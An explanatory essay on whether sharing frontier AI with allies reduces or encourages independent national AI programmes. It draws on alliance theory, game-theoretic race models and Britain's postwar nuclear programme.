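# Does sharing frontier AI with allies reduce or spur independent capability races?

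## What can be shared with an ally, and why it may still build its own

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the ability to train them. In 2026 a few companies in the United States and China produce such models, and both governments can restrict who uses them abroad. Every other state, including America's closest allies, depends to some degree on a supplier it does not control. Some allied governments accept this dependence, while others want an independent programme, in which they build and control the capability themselves.

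Sharing frontier AI could either weaken or strengthen an ally's wish for a domestic model. An ally that can already use the best models has less reason to spend billions on building its own. Having fewer developers should also ease the capability race, in which states hurry to build because others are building and may skimp on safety to save time. But access creates dependence. Once an ally's banks, ministries and network defenders rely on a foreign model, its government has far more to lose if the supply stops, and may want a domestic model for that reason. In June 2026, an American export-control order led the developer Anthropic to temporarily switch off its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every user, including allies.

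### Forms of sharing

A promise to share AI can mean anything from a customer account to a seat in the laboratory. The main arrangements, in rising order of how much control passes to the ally, are these:

- Hosted access: the ally uses a model that stays on the supplier's computers. Foreign companies and ministries ordinarily use closed American models this way. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, stress that an administrative order can end such access without notice, and that customers usually have no remedy in contract.
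- Early access for safety testing: an ally's specialists examine a model before or soon after release. They may see more than a customer does. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart compared a Chinese model with leading American ones, and ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off. The ally comes away knowing what the model can do, but without the model.
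- Access to computing power: the leader lets the ally buy the advanced chips that training and running models require. These chips will run anyone's model, including one the ally trains itself.
- A copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer, given enough computing power.
- Joint development: the ally's engineers help to design and train the model, as British scientists helped to design the first atomic bombs. They go home knowing how to do it again.

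A supplier can withdraw hosted access and early testing at will, whatever it has promised. The ally keeps any chips, weights and know-how it has received if relations worsen, but these become outdated, and the supplier can still refuse to share the next generation.

Governments have already shared capabilities with some states while withholding them from others. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. It favoured eighteen close allies, shut out states under arms embargoes almost completely, and limited how much computing power the rest could import. It also put model weights under American export control for the first time, covering closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that allies in the middle tier objected, and that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May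 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

The terms of early testing are even looser. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the British defence think tank, distinguishes three groups that want special access: governments, independent evaluators, and cyber defenders who use models to find holes in their own systems. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate access" but never defines it. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview of models above a classified threshold, which the US government receives before any other country. An allied government therefore cannot tell what priority it has for access, or why.

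### Abandonment and entrapment

The standard account of why a weaker state doubts a stronger friend comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Snyder examined states that had already allied against an adversary. Each must keep deciding how firmly to support its partner without being sure what the partner will do, and each risks abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give support that it promised or that its partner expected. Entrapment is being drawn by an ally into a conflict or policy that serves the ally's interests and not one's own. Snyder credited both concepts to a 1981 book by Michael Mandelbaum.

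Snyder at one point limited "abandonment" to breaking a specific alliance obligation. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include desertion in peacetime as well as in war. The broader sense fits AI better, because alliance treaties commit allies to help against armed attack and do not mention AI models.

Measures a government takes to avoid entrapment, or being pulled into an ally's war, tend to increase the risk that the ally will abandon it, and vice versa. If the government distances itself from a reckless ally's policies, the ally begins to doubt its support and looks for a more dependable partner. If it backs the ally unconditionally for fear of losing it, the ally grows confident and takes bigger risks. A state can restrain its ally by threatening to withhold support, but only if the threat is believable, and a believable threat also makes the ally look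 elsewhere.

The risk of entrapment seems to matter less for the United States than the theory suggests. Beckley reviewed several decades of American conflicts in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* and found that alliances had pulled the country into far fewer of them than many observers assume. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that weaker allies usually fear abandonment more than entrapment, but can fear both at once because they lack the means to prevent or escape either. Their example is Japan in the late 1950s, which hosted American bases, had little influence over American policy, and worried about being drawn into a war with the Soviet Union or China.

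An ally that relies on another country's AI is more likely to be entrapped in that country's policies than in its wars. If the ally's government offices run on an American model, it might have to adopt American export rules towards third countries, or soften its own regulation of AI companies, to keep the service.

The strength of these fears depends a good deal on how much each ally needs the other. Snyder compared two French alliances before 1914. France strengthened its alliance with Russia by increasing its own commitment, but strengthened its ties with Britain by getting a firmer commitment from London. He explained that France was the more dependent partner in the first case and Britain in the second. On AI, nearly all American allies need the United States more than it needs them, as France did with Russia. They still have some leverage because, as Snyder also observed, a stronger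 ally depends indirectly on weaker ones. In his day, the American interest was in containing Soviet power. An equivalent today would be keeping allies from adopting Chinese models.

Snyder argues that a vague commitment gives the stronger state bargaining power over its ally, while a firm one gives up that power. The stronger state therefore prefers vaguer wording than its ally does. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* describes how the Philippines, newly independent and unable to defend itself, pressed a reluctant United States for a precise security guarantee, and dropped its demand for larger Japanese reparations in the process. The Mutual Defense Treaty of 1951 gave the Philippines less than it wanted but more than the United States had first meant to give.

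The partner's record also matters. Leppo lists earlier breaches of alliances among the things states use to judge reliability, along with peacefulness, political stability and political similarity. When he surveyed South Koreans, an unreliable partner lowered their trust in the agreement and made them more willing to loosen military integration. The survey measured citizens' attitudes, and a government with an army to supply might go ahead despite its doubts. But the results do suggest that a past breach affects how people view later promises.

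### What the ally should do if the theory is right

Snyder wrote about armies, so his theory applies to AI models by analogy. The analogy is reasonable to the extent that frontier models have become part of national cyber defence, as Woodward and Rogoyski argue. For an ally that receives hosted access, the two fears lead to the following predictions.

| The leader's decision | The ally's fear of abandonment | The ally's fear of entrapment |
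|---|---|---|
| Grants access | Falls at first, and the reason to build falls with it; returns as reliance grows, unless the commitment is firm | Rises, because the leader can attach conditions |
| Refuses access | Rises; the ally builds if it can, or finds another supplier | Stays low, because there is no service to threaten |
| Grants access, then withdraws it | Rises most: the ally already depends on the service and has now seen it fail | Rises if the leader wants something in return for restoring it |

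On this reasoning, an ally should want its own model more if a supplier withdraws access than if the supplier had never offered it. Restoring access would not fully undo the effect, since the ally would know the supplier had broken its commitment before.

An independent programme is attractive because it addresses the fears of both abandonment and entrapment. Diplomacy forces a government to choose between moving closer to its ally and moving away, but a government with its own capability can both survive desertion and refuse demands. Peh and colleagues note that smaller states have responded to entrapment by building up their own forces to get some distance from an aggressive ally. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, found a similar response to abandonment in American alliances of the 1960s and 1970s, where Washington treated reassurance as a way to discourage allies from seeking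 nuclear weapons or a separate understanding with Moscow.

Fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment can both lead an ally to start the same programme, so the programme alone doesn't show which fear is behind it, but the ally's reaction to better terms might. An ally that feared abandonment should slow or end its programme if it gets a firmer promise or a copy of the weights. If the fear was entrapment, a firmer promise of hosted access should make little difference, because the leader would still set the conditions.

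Leaders still have a reason to withhold promises of support. Blankenship calls reassurance puzzling because it gives up a patron's best bargaining tool, the threat of abandonment. Keeping allies unsure makes them spend more on their own defence, but it also makes them think about leaving, and the patron has to worry most about the allies that are able to leave.

Snyder's model leaves out domestic politics, an omission that matters more for AI than it did for armies. He made it for simplicity and space, and treated states as single rational actors. But an allied government may pay for a national AI model to create jobs, please a local company or gain prestige, even if its foreign supplier is perfectly reliable. On the supply side, Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI developers answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government, which makes any assurance about future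 access harder to believe.

### Chokepoints

In Snyder's account, a state can hurt an ally by failing to help it. In 2019, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a more active form of harm, which they called weaponised interdependence. Many global services run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch the traffic that passes through (the panopticon effect). Their examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure.

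Woodward and Rogoyski extend the argument to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud computers that serve them. Hosted access exposes an ally to both surveillance and being cut off, since every question its officials ask a model goes to a foreign company's machines. Running a copy of the weights on domestic hardware removes the surveillance and, for that one model, the risk of being cut off.

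They also sum up how this literature suggests victims will respond: "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." As evidence they cite the reaction to the June 2026 order, a scramble over trust, hedging and alternative suppliers. That reaction supports the claim that coercion makes customers look for a way out. It is much weaker evidence that they will build frontier models, because changing suppliers is also a way out and costs far less.

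### Wanting a model and being able to build one

Fear can explain why a government wants its own frontier model, but building one also takes money, chips and people with rare skills. Sharing affects these resources separately from how much the government wants its own model.

Hosted access should weaken an ally's wish to build its own frontier AI and add little to its ability to do so, although a model's answers can be used to train another model. Chips add directly to that ability. A copy of the weights may reassure a government that fears being cut off, but it also gives local engineers a finished system to study and adapt. Joint development does the most both to reassure an ally and to equip it. In general, the kinds of sharing that most reassure an ally also most equip it, so a leader that shares generously is relying on the ally no longer wanting to use what it has learned to build its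 own.

Refusing to share frontier AI makes an ally want its own more but leaves it less able to build it. How long refusal can hold an ally back is debatable. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 Washington had dismantled most of the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem returning with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. The comparison fits frontier training less well, because encryption software runs on an ordinary computer, whereas the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI.

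Cost is a further obstacle. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of frontier AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, an ally that needed three years to match today's best model would by then face a frontier 8 to 43 times as expensive. They conclude that all but a handful of states can achieve only part of what is called sovereign AI, meaning national control over some layer of the technology. These states can run models at home and govern data and deployment, but they cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

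A cut-off may leave most allies strongly wanting their own models but unable to build them, or lead them to switch to somebody else's open-weight model. RUSI expects restriction to push countries both towards developing their own models and towards open weights, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Open-weight models are a real but weaker fallback. In the July 2026 comparison by the British and American institutes, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Allies that switched to Chinese models would also still depend on a foreign government, since Beijing could restrict future models.

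### Four questions for each case

An ally's desire to build its own AI and its ability to do so can move in opposite directions, so its behavior alone may not show the effect of sharing. An ally that builds nothing may be content or unable to build, and one that builds might have done so even without sharing. Four questions help distinguish these cases.

1. What exactly did the leader share or withhold? "Cooperation" might mean hosted access on revocable terms or a set of blueprints, and the predictions for the two differ. The firmness of the promise belongs here as well.

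2. Did the ally's plans predate that decision? If ministers had approved a programme before the refusal, the refusal did not cause it, though it may have sped it up. Reverse causation is a danger too. By Blankenship's account patrons reassure most where the threat of exit is most credible, so a leader may share with an ally because that ally is close to building. A simple comparison would then make sharing look like a cause of independent programmes.

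3. What did the ally then spend and build? Announcements are cheap, particularly under the heading of sovereignty, a word that governments have applied to everything from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. Budgets, installed computing power and working systems are better evidence, along with the layer they belong to: data, chips, running models or training them.

4. What happened to safety? A second programme is not careless merely because it is separate. The worry is about haste, so the evidence to look for is skipped tests, accidents, or warnings that managers overrode to meet a date. Refusal can also do harm on the leader's side. RUSI reports that as models grow more sophisticated, outside evaluators need more access to find their security flaws, and a government that shuts out its allies' testers gives up some of the people who might have found them.

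## A formal model in which the leader shares results and the follower stays out of the race

Fear of abandonment can explain why an ally wants its own frontier AI, but not how much the ally would sacrifice to get it or how much the leader would give up to prevent it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a bargain in which a state that leads in AI shares some of its discoveries and, in return, a state that is behind does no research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not using it to build weapons. Stafford and Trager had rivals such as the United States and China in mind, and some of their results change when the two states are allies.

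### The race and the deal

The model has two states, a leader and a follower. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the gap is the number of discoveries by which the leader is ahead. The game runs in periods, which one can think of as years. In each period:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making one discovery. It also has a fixed chance of causing a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals misuse, which hurts both states equally.
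3. A discovery that advances the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic balance for good. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries this will take. The state that gets there first receives a prize in every later period, the other suffers a loss in every later period, and the race ends.
4. If the race is still on, the state that is ahead can hand over as much of its extra knowledge as it likes.

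Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A state that is the only one with a discovery gets the whole benefit each period, but if both states have it, each gets half. The leader therefore gives up some of this benefit by sharing, even if it goes on to win.

Under the deal, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. The follower does no research. It causes no failures with the discoveries it receives, because the leader has already made and corrected the mistakes. If the leader fails to share, or the follower does any research, the deal ends for good and the race begins. The leader never shares the final discovery, transformative AI itself, so a follower that accepts the deal accepts that the leader will get there first.

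### A worked example

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time, and one frontier discovery in ten is transformative. Each state that does research causes failures that reduce both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period, the winner's prize is 1 a period and the loser's penalty is 4 a period. Both states value a payoff next period at 95 per cent of the same payoff today (a discount factor of 0.95).

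For the follower, the choice looks like this:

| In each period until the race ends | Follower races | Follower accepts the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of its research | 1 | 0 |
| Expected cost to it of its own failures | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expected cost to it of the leader's failures | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of gaining a discovery | 40% | 36% |
| Chance of reaching transformative AI first | Depends on the gap | None |

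By accepting, the follower saves 1.25 per period and learns almost as fast as it would alone. But it gives up any chance of winning, which would let it gain 1 per period forever instead of losing 4, a difference of 5.

Without a deal, this follower would race no matter how far behind it was. Each new discovery brings it 0.45 per period (half of 0.9), starting next period and continuing forever, which is worth 8.55 today. A 40 per cent chance of that income is worth 3.42, well above the research cost of 1.25. By accepting the deal, the follower gives up profitable research but gets nearly the same knowledge for free.

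The follower's decision depends on its chance of winning. Under the model's assumptions, a follower one discovery behind would win about 35 per cent of races, and it refuses the deal. A follower two discoveries behind would win about 24 per cent. It accepts because the savings are worth more than that chance of winning, and it would also accept at any larger gap.

Unlike the follower, the leader prefers to share only when the gap is small. It can cheat by making a new discovery and withholding the older one it owes. This preserves a monopoly worth an extra 0.45 a period, again 8.55 in today's terms, but it starts a race. The follower's failures during that race would reduce the leader's payoff by less than 3 in total, which is too little to deter cheating unless the leader also faces a serious risk of losing. It faces that risk at a gap of 1 or 2, but at 3 or more the follower is too unlikely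 to catch up, so the leader refuses to share. Both states accept only when the gap is exactly 2.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect: the follower must be close enough to worry the leader, but not so close that it would rather try to win. The effect appears when discoveries are frequent and moderately valuable, few of them are transformative, and a lot depends on winning. Surprisingly, the deal needs high stakes, which one might expect to make cooperation harder. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1, the deal failed at every gap between leader and follower. The follower would always have accepted, but the leader no longer minded a race enough to share anything.

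When ordinary discoveries are worth less, Stafford and Trager see a different pattern, which they call the Hopeless Laggard effect. A follower far enough behind then accepts a deal, or stays out of the race without one because its research would not be worthwhile. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, it would stay out without a deal if a discovery were worth less than about 0.33 per period. If failures do enough harm, the leader may share even with a follower that has no chance of winning, just to prevent its accidents.

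### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

The leader could instead pay the follower to stay out. A single large payment would not work, because no court could stop the follower from taking the money and racing anyway. Regular payments would also fail, because the gap widens while only the leader does research. Eventually the follower is too far behind to make a credible threat to race, and the leader can stop paying. A follower that expects this will start racing shortly before that point, and a leader that expects the follower to race will stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the two never reach an agreement.

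Shared knowledge avoids this because the follower keeps up. It stays as able to resume the race as it was on the day it signed, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing. Cash can still work when discoveries are slow, because the follower can expect many years of payments before the leader stops, and Stafford and Trager found some conditions in which only a cash deal works. Sharing knowledge works better when discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is far off.

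The deal can also hold when cheating is possible. In one extension of the model, the follower can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if that research causes a failure. The follower still complies if transformative AI is distant enough or failures are damaging enough. In another extension, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. This works for some parameter values, but the deal can collapse through bad luck if the leader has nothing new to share when a discovery is due.

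Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more concerned about secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They modelled two AI companies that can speed up or slow down but cannot share technology. In the cooperative outcome they study most closely, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research, while the follower races to catch up. If a company can hide its newest capabilities for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

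### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states, including allies of both superpowers, objected because the treaty would let five countries keep weapons that nobody else could have. In the second half of 1967, the superpowers began revising the text. The final version protected civilian programmes from intrusive inspections and committed all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968.

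Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. Several of the objecting countries could have built a bomb within about a decade, which made the superpowers willing to offer something. Most of the others were far enough from a bomb to find civilian help a good trade.

Dane Swango, who studied the treaty's design, disputes that it was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced weapons, and that it was willing to help some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever Washington intended, the promise of help was essential to getting the other states to agree.

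The evidence on the later effects of civilian nuclear help is mixed. Several studies found that states receiving it were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, as one would expect if it gave them useful skills. One of them, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that after India's nuclear test of 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining such agreements, and that this persuaded some states to join. These findings suggest that help restrains states better when it comes with an obligation. But states that never wanted a bomb would have been the most willing to sign, so the treaty may have had less effect than the correlation suggests.

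About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Civilian reactors do not fully explain why allies abstained, since many also had a security guarantee from a nuclear power. Stafford and Trager acknowledge this and add that minor powers under such protection will accept risks from forgoing a technology that major powers would not accept. The example also differs from AI in timing, because the nuclear states already had the bomb when they made their offer, while an AI leader would have to keep sharing during the race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is one of the later proposals to adapt the arrangement to AI.

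### How dangerous is a second programme?

In *The IAEA Solution*, every research programme has the same fixed chance of causing a failure, and neither state can choose to be more careful. A second programme therefore always adds danger. Other models allow states to choose how careful to be, and in most of them the danger depends heavily on how much each side minds losing.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each decide when to deploy a risky technology and how powerful a version to use. A state that uses a more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. Waiting lets a state learn to use the technology safely, but its rival may win in the meantime. Enmity ranges from 0, where a state does not mind losing, to 1, where losing is as bad for it as the disaster.

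In this model, more enmity never lowers the risk. The risk is often highest when the follower is behind but still capable, and strongly averse to losing. It then risks deploying a technology it barely understands, because waiting would probably mean defeat. If it catches up, it can be more careful, so a close race between enemies can be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is low, the follower waits, and if enmity is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything until it has mastered the technology.

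To illustrate low enmity, Stafford and colleagues write that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed in trying to catch up, whereas Russia might. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, make a similar guess about the United States, which they say would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Both remarks are plausible, but they only illustrate an assumption, and neither paper examined how Britain behaved when it built its own bomb.

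But low enmity also makes modest safety improvements more likely to backfire. Making a technology somewhat safer can encourage states on fairly good terms to deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone, whereas bitter enemies would have deployed them anyway. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states mostly hold back when the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above 20 per cent per attempt, but always deploy it when that risk falls below 17 per cent. A leader that shares partial safety findings with an ally could therefore make the ally less cautious, although a large enough improvement reduces the risk of disaster at any level of enmity.

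The number of competitors also matters. In a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by neglecting safety. When no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × n),

or zero if that number is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity on the same scale from 0 to 1, and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster and five teams an 80 per cent chance. At an enmity of 0.1, even ten teams face none. The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so on this account a group of friendly programmes would be fairly harmless.

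But the model assumes that every team feels the same about every other. A British frontier programme might pose little threat to American developers but still look to China like another competitor on the opposing side. Chinese developers might then speed up, and American ones might speed up in response. None of these models includes two allies and a common adversary, so they cannot be used to estimate how large that effect would be.

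Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams, which usually increase the danger, reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that situation only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extended this model to races in which the team with the best technology may still lose through bad luck. They asked whether states behave more safely when they know how advanced their rivals are. States that learn how far apart they are compete less if the gap is large, but cut corners to get ahead if it is small. Openness is usually safer overall, except in highly decisive races, where even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

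Their historical examples include the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned the Soviet Union had only 4. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is their example of the opposite situation, in which everyone could see the gap was wide and most states chose not to race.

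Most American allies are far behind in AI, so letting them use the best models should discourage them from competing by showing them how wide the gap is. The effect would be weaker if developers held back better models and allies saw only the released ones.

Fudenberg and Koh give another reason to worry less about a follower's programme. In their model, only the most advanced system poses a danger, so a follower adds no direct risk until it reaches the frontier. That assumption is reasonable for some dangers, such as losing control of an AI more capable than any before it. It is less convincing for theft or misuse, because criminals could do harm with a stolen model that was a year out of date.

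### Do allies fit the model?

Stafford and Trager's model fits allies worst in its assumptions about the prize. Its follower suffers badly if the leader wins, so it must be compensated for staying out. Most American allies would much rather see the United States develop transformative AI first than see China do so. Losing to the United States would hurt them little, so the low-stakes version of the example applies. In that version, the follower would stay out in return for shared discoveries whatever the gap between them, and the leader has no reason to share. Taken literally, the model predicts that the United States would share nothing with its allies.

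The United States does share with allies, so it must have reasons that the model leaves out. Most obviously, the model has no adversary. American leaders may want allies to be strong enough to resist China, or to keep them from buying Chinese models. American companies also want customers. An ally normally pays to use a hosted model, whereas the leader in Stafford and Trager's model gives knowledge away to prevent a race.

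A wide technology gap may also be less of an obstacle to sharing when the follower is an ally. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models technology that is useful for both civilian production and weapons. In the model, the leader is more likely to block a transfer when the follower is far behind and conflict is likely, because the follower would put much of its new capability into arms. If peace were certain, neither side would object to sharing. Data on patents registered across borders between 1995 and 2018 fit the prediction. Leaders transferred relatively less technology to followers where there was conflict and where the gap was wide, with sanctions used as a proxy for conflict.

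In Stafford and Trager's deal, the follower permanently owns whatever the leader has shared, so if the leader stops sharing, the follower can start racing from the level it has reached. An ally with hosted access, by contrast, benefits from the technology only while the access lasts, and gains little of the knowledge needed to build it. Stafford and Trager mention hosted access only in a footnote, as another way to compensate a follower, and do not model it.

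Their reasoning about cash suggests that a follower receiving only hosted access would lose leverage as the leader pulled ahead. Suppose the follower in the worked example starts two discoveries behind and does no research. The leader makes four discoveries every ten periods on average, so after ten periods the gap has grown from 2 to about 6, and the follower's chance of winning a race has fallen from 24 per cent to about 6 per cent. The follower can still threaten to resume research, but the threat no longer gives the leader much reason to keep the service running.

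A follower that foresees this has a reason to keep some research going from the start, even while the service works well. Hosted access would then fail to produce the intended restraint. On a smaller scale, Woodward and Rogoyski similarly advise organisations to have at least two independent suppliers and an open-weight fallback, and to test the switch regularly for security-critical work. Such a fallback would limit the damage from a cut-off and let an ally threaten to take its business elsewhere, which is probably more believable than a threat to build a frontier model.

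A second programme may not be realistic for most allies. The model gives both states the same research costs and chance of success, and lets a follower that has done nothing for twenty years start again at full speed. Real research teams break up when the work stops, and the cost of matching the frontier has been rising steeply. Both facts make smaller allies more likely to fall into the Hopeless Laggard case, in which they stay out whether or not the leader shares. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likewise predicts that some nations will give up on national AI and use their allies' systems.

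For the few allies that could plausibly build frontier models, a regular transfer of older technology comes closest to Stafford and Trager's deal. They suggest that a leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date. Sharing the previous generation's model weights would only partly achieve this, because an ally could not learn from weights alone how to train the next model. The ally's ability to resume the race would also depend on keeping its own researchers employed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly allowed states that gave up nuclear weapons to do civilian nuclear research.

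## Britain, 1946–1957: cut off from American nuclear knowledge

Britain and the United States pooled their research on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Congress ended the partnership in August 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. But British ministers had approved a plutonium factory seven months before Congress acted. This timing makes it harder to use Britain as evidence that withdrawing help provokes an ally more than never offering it.

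### The wartime partnership

Britain led at first. In the spring of 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, could make an enormously powerful bomb. A committee of senior scientists agreed in July 1941 that Britain could build one, and by September Winston Churchill and the chiefs of staff had approved the project. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes this as the first decision by any state to acquire an atomic bomb. The project's cover name was Tube Alloys.

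President Roosevelt soon proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest. Some also did not want to depend on the Americans. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned him in 1941 that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to everyone else. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy".

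A year later the Americans were in the stronger position. Their Manhattan Project was growing fast, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant. Now the Americans hesitated to let the British in. Churchill and Roosevelt settled the matter in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement, which pooled the two countries' efforts. Each government promised not to use the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent, and not to pass information to third parties.

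British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project. Many worked on bomb design at Los Alamos or on enriching uranium, but James Chadwick, who led the British team, was the only scientist among them who could visit the reactors that made plutonium. In 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, that full collaboration would continue after the war "until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt told nobody in his government. After his death, American officials were puzzled when the British mentioned the agreement, and could not find the American copy.

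### The McMahon Act

In November 1945 the new leaders, President Truman and Prime Minister Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada that promised full and effective cooperation on atomic energy, but Britain received little information afterwards. That December, while Congress was deciding who should run the American nuclear programme in peacetime, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to move it from the army to a civilian commission. The first version allowed fairly generous exchange of scientific information, in a section titled "Dissemination of Information".

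In February 1946 news broke that a Soviet defector had exposed a spy ring in Canada. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, told senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the project, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The senators retitled the atomic energy bill's section on information "Control of Information" and made it much stricter. The resulting Atomic Energy Act barred the government from sharing data on nuclear weapons, the production of their materials or even nuclear power, with penalties up to death. The House passed it by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

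Congress made no exception for Britain, and most members did not know that Britain expected one. Roosevelt had made the Quebec Agreement on his own authority without showing it to the Senate. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that Congress would not have passed such an Act if senators had seen the agreement. That seems generous, because officials who knew about the wartime arrangements, including Groves, had opposed further sharing.

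The cut-off was never complete. Britain was receiving half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo under a wartime arrangement, and the United States badly needed more for its own programme. In a 1948 compromise, Britain gave up some of the uranium and its right to consent to the use of American bombs, and received limited technical information in return. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons. That prospect ended in early 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, was exposed as having given the Soviet Union secrets he learned at Los Alamos.

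### Building the bomb

Britain had too little money to pursue more than one route to a bomb. British scientists estimated that making bombs from enriched uranium would cost about ten times as much as making the same number from plutonium, so they chose plutonium. A single reactor would cost about £20 million and a pair between £30 million and £35 million. The government built two at Windscale, on the coast of Cumberland in north-west England. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a set of extracts from Gowing's official history, gives their planned output as enough plutonium for 15 bombs a year. In 1948 the chiefs of staff asked for 200 bombs by 1957.

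Canada supplied some of what the United States withheld. A British team working there had to design the process for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, with only 20 milligrams of it to work with. Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of building the factories, then had to scale the process up to an industrial plant that might be impossible to enter for repairs once it was running. In the summer of 1949, with the Canadian pilot plant a year late, Hinton complained that the urgency of the programme "demands that we take risks which are quite abnormal". The pilot plant worked, and Windscale produced its first plutonium metal on 31 March 1952, the deadline Hinton had promised.

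Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. The air force received its first bombs in November 1953, but had no suitable aircraft to carry them until 1955. Britain had ten bombs that year and fourteen in 1956, fewer than it had once planned to make in a single year.

### Would Britain have built one anyway?

The sequence of decisions makes it hard to treat the McMahon Act as the start of the British programme.

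| Date | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | | Attlee sets up a committee to study a British nuclear programme |
| November 1945 | Truman promises full and effective cooperation | |
| December 1945 | McMahon introduces his bill | Ministers approve a reactor and a plutonium plant |
| July 1946 | | The chiefs of staff recommend acquiring nuclear weapons |
| August 1946 | Truman signs the McMahon Act | |
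| January 1947 | The Act takes effect | Ministers decide to build a bomb |

Ministers approved the plutonium plant a month after Truman's promise. They did not decide on the bomb itself until a week after the Act took effect, by which time United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy had also stalled. The Act may well have tipped that decision. But a government willing to rely on its ally had no need to order a plutonium plant "with the highest urgency and importance", as Attlee's committee did.

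Chadwick and other senior advisers suggested the more cautious course of building the reactors in Canada, far from British towns, and the Americans liked the idea. But the British government could not afford to pay in Canadian dollars, so Canada would have owned and controlled the reactors. Ministers rejected the plan because they would not accept that arrangement even with one of Britain's closest allies.

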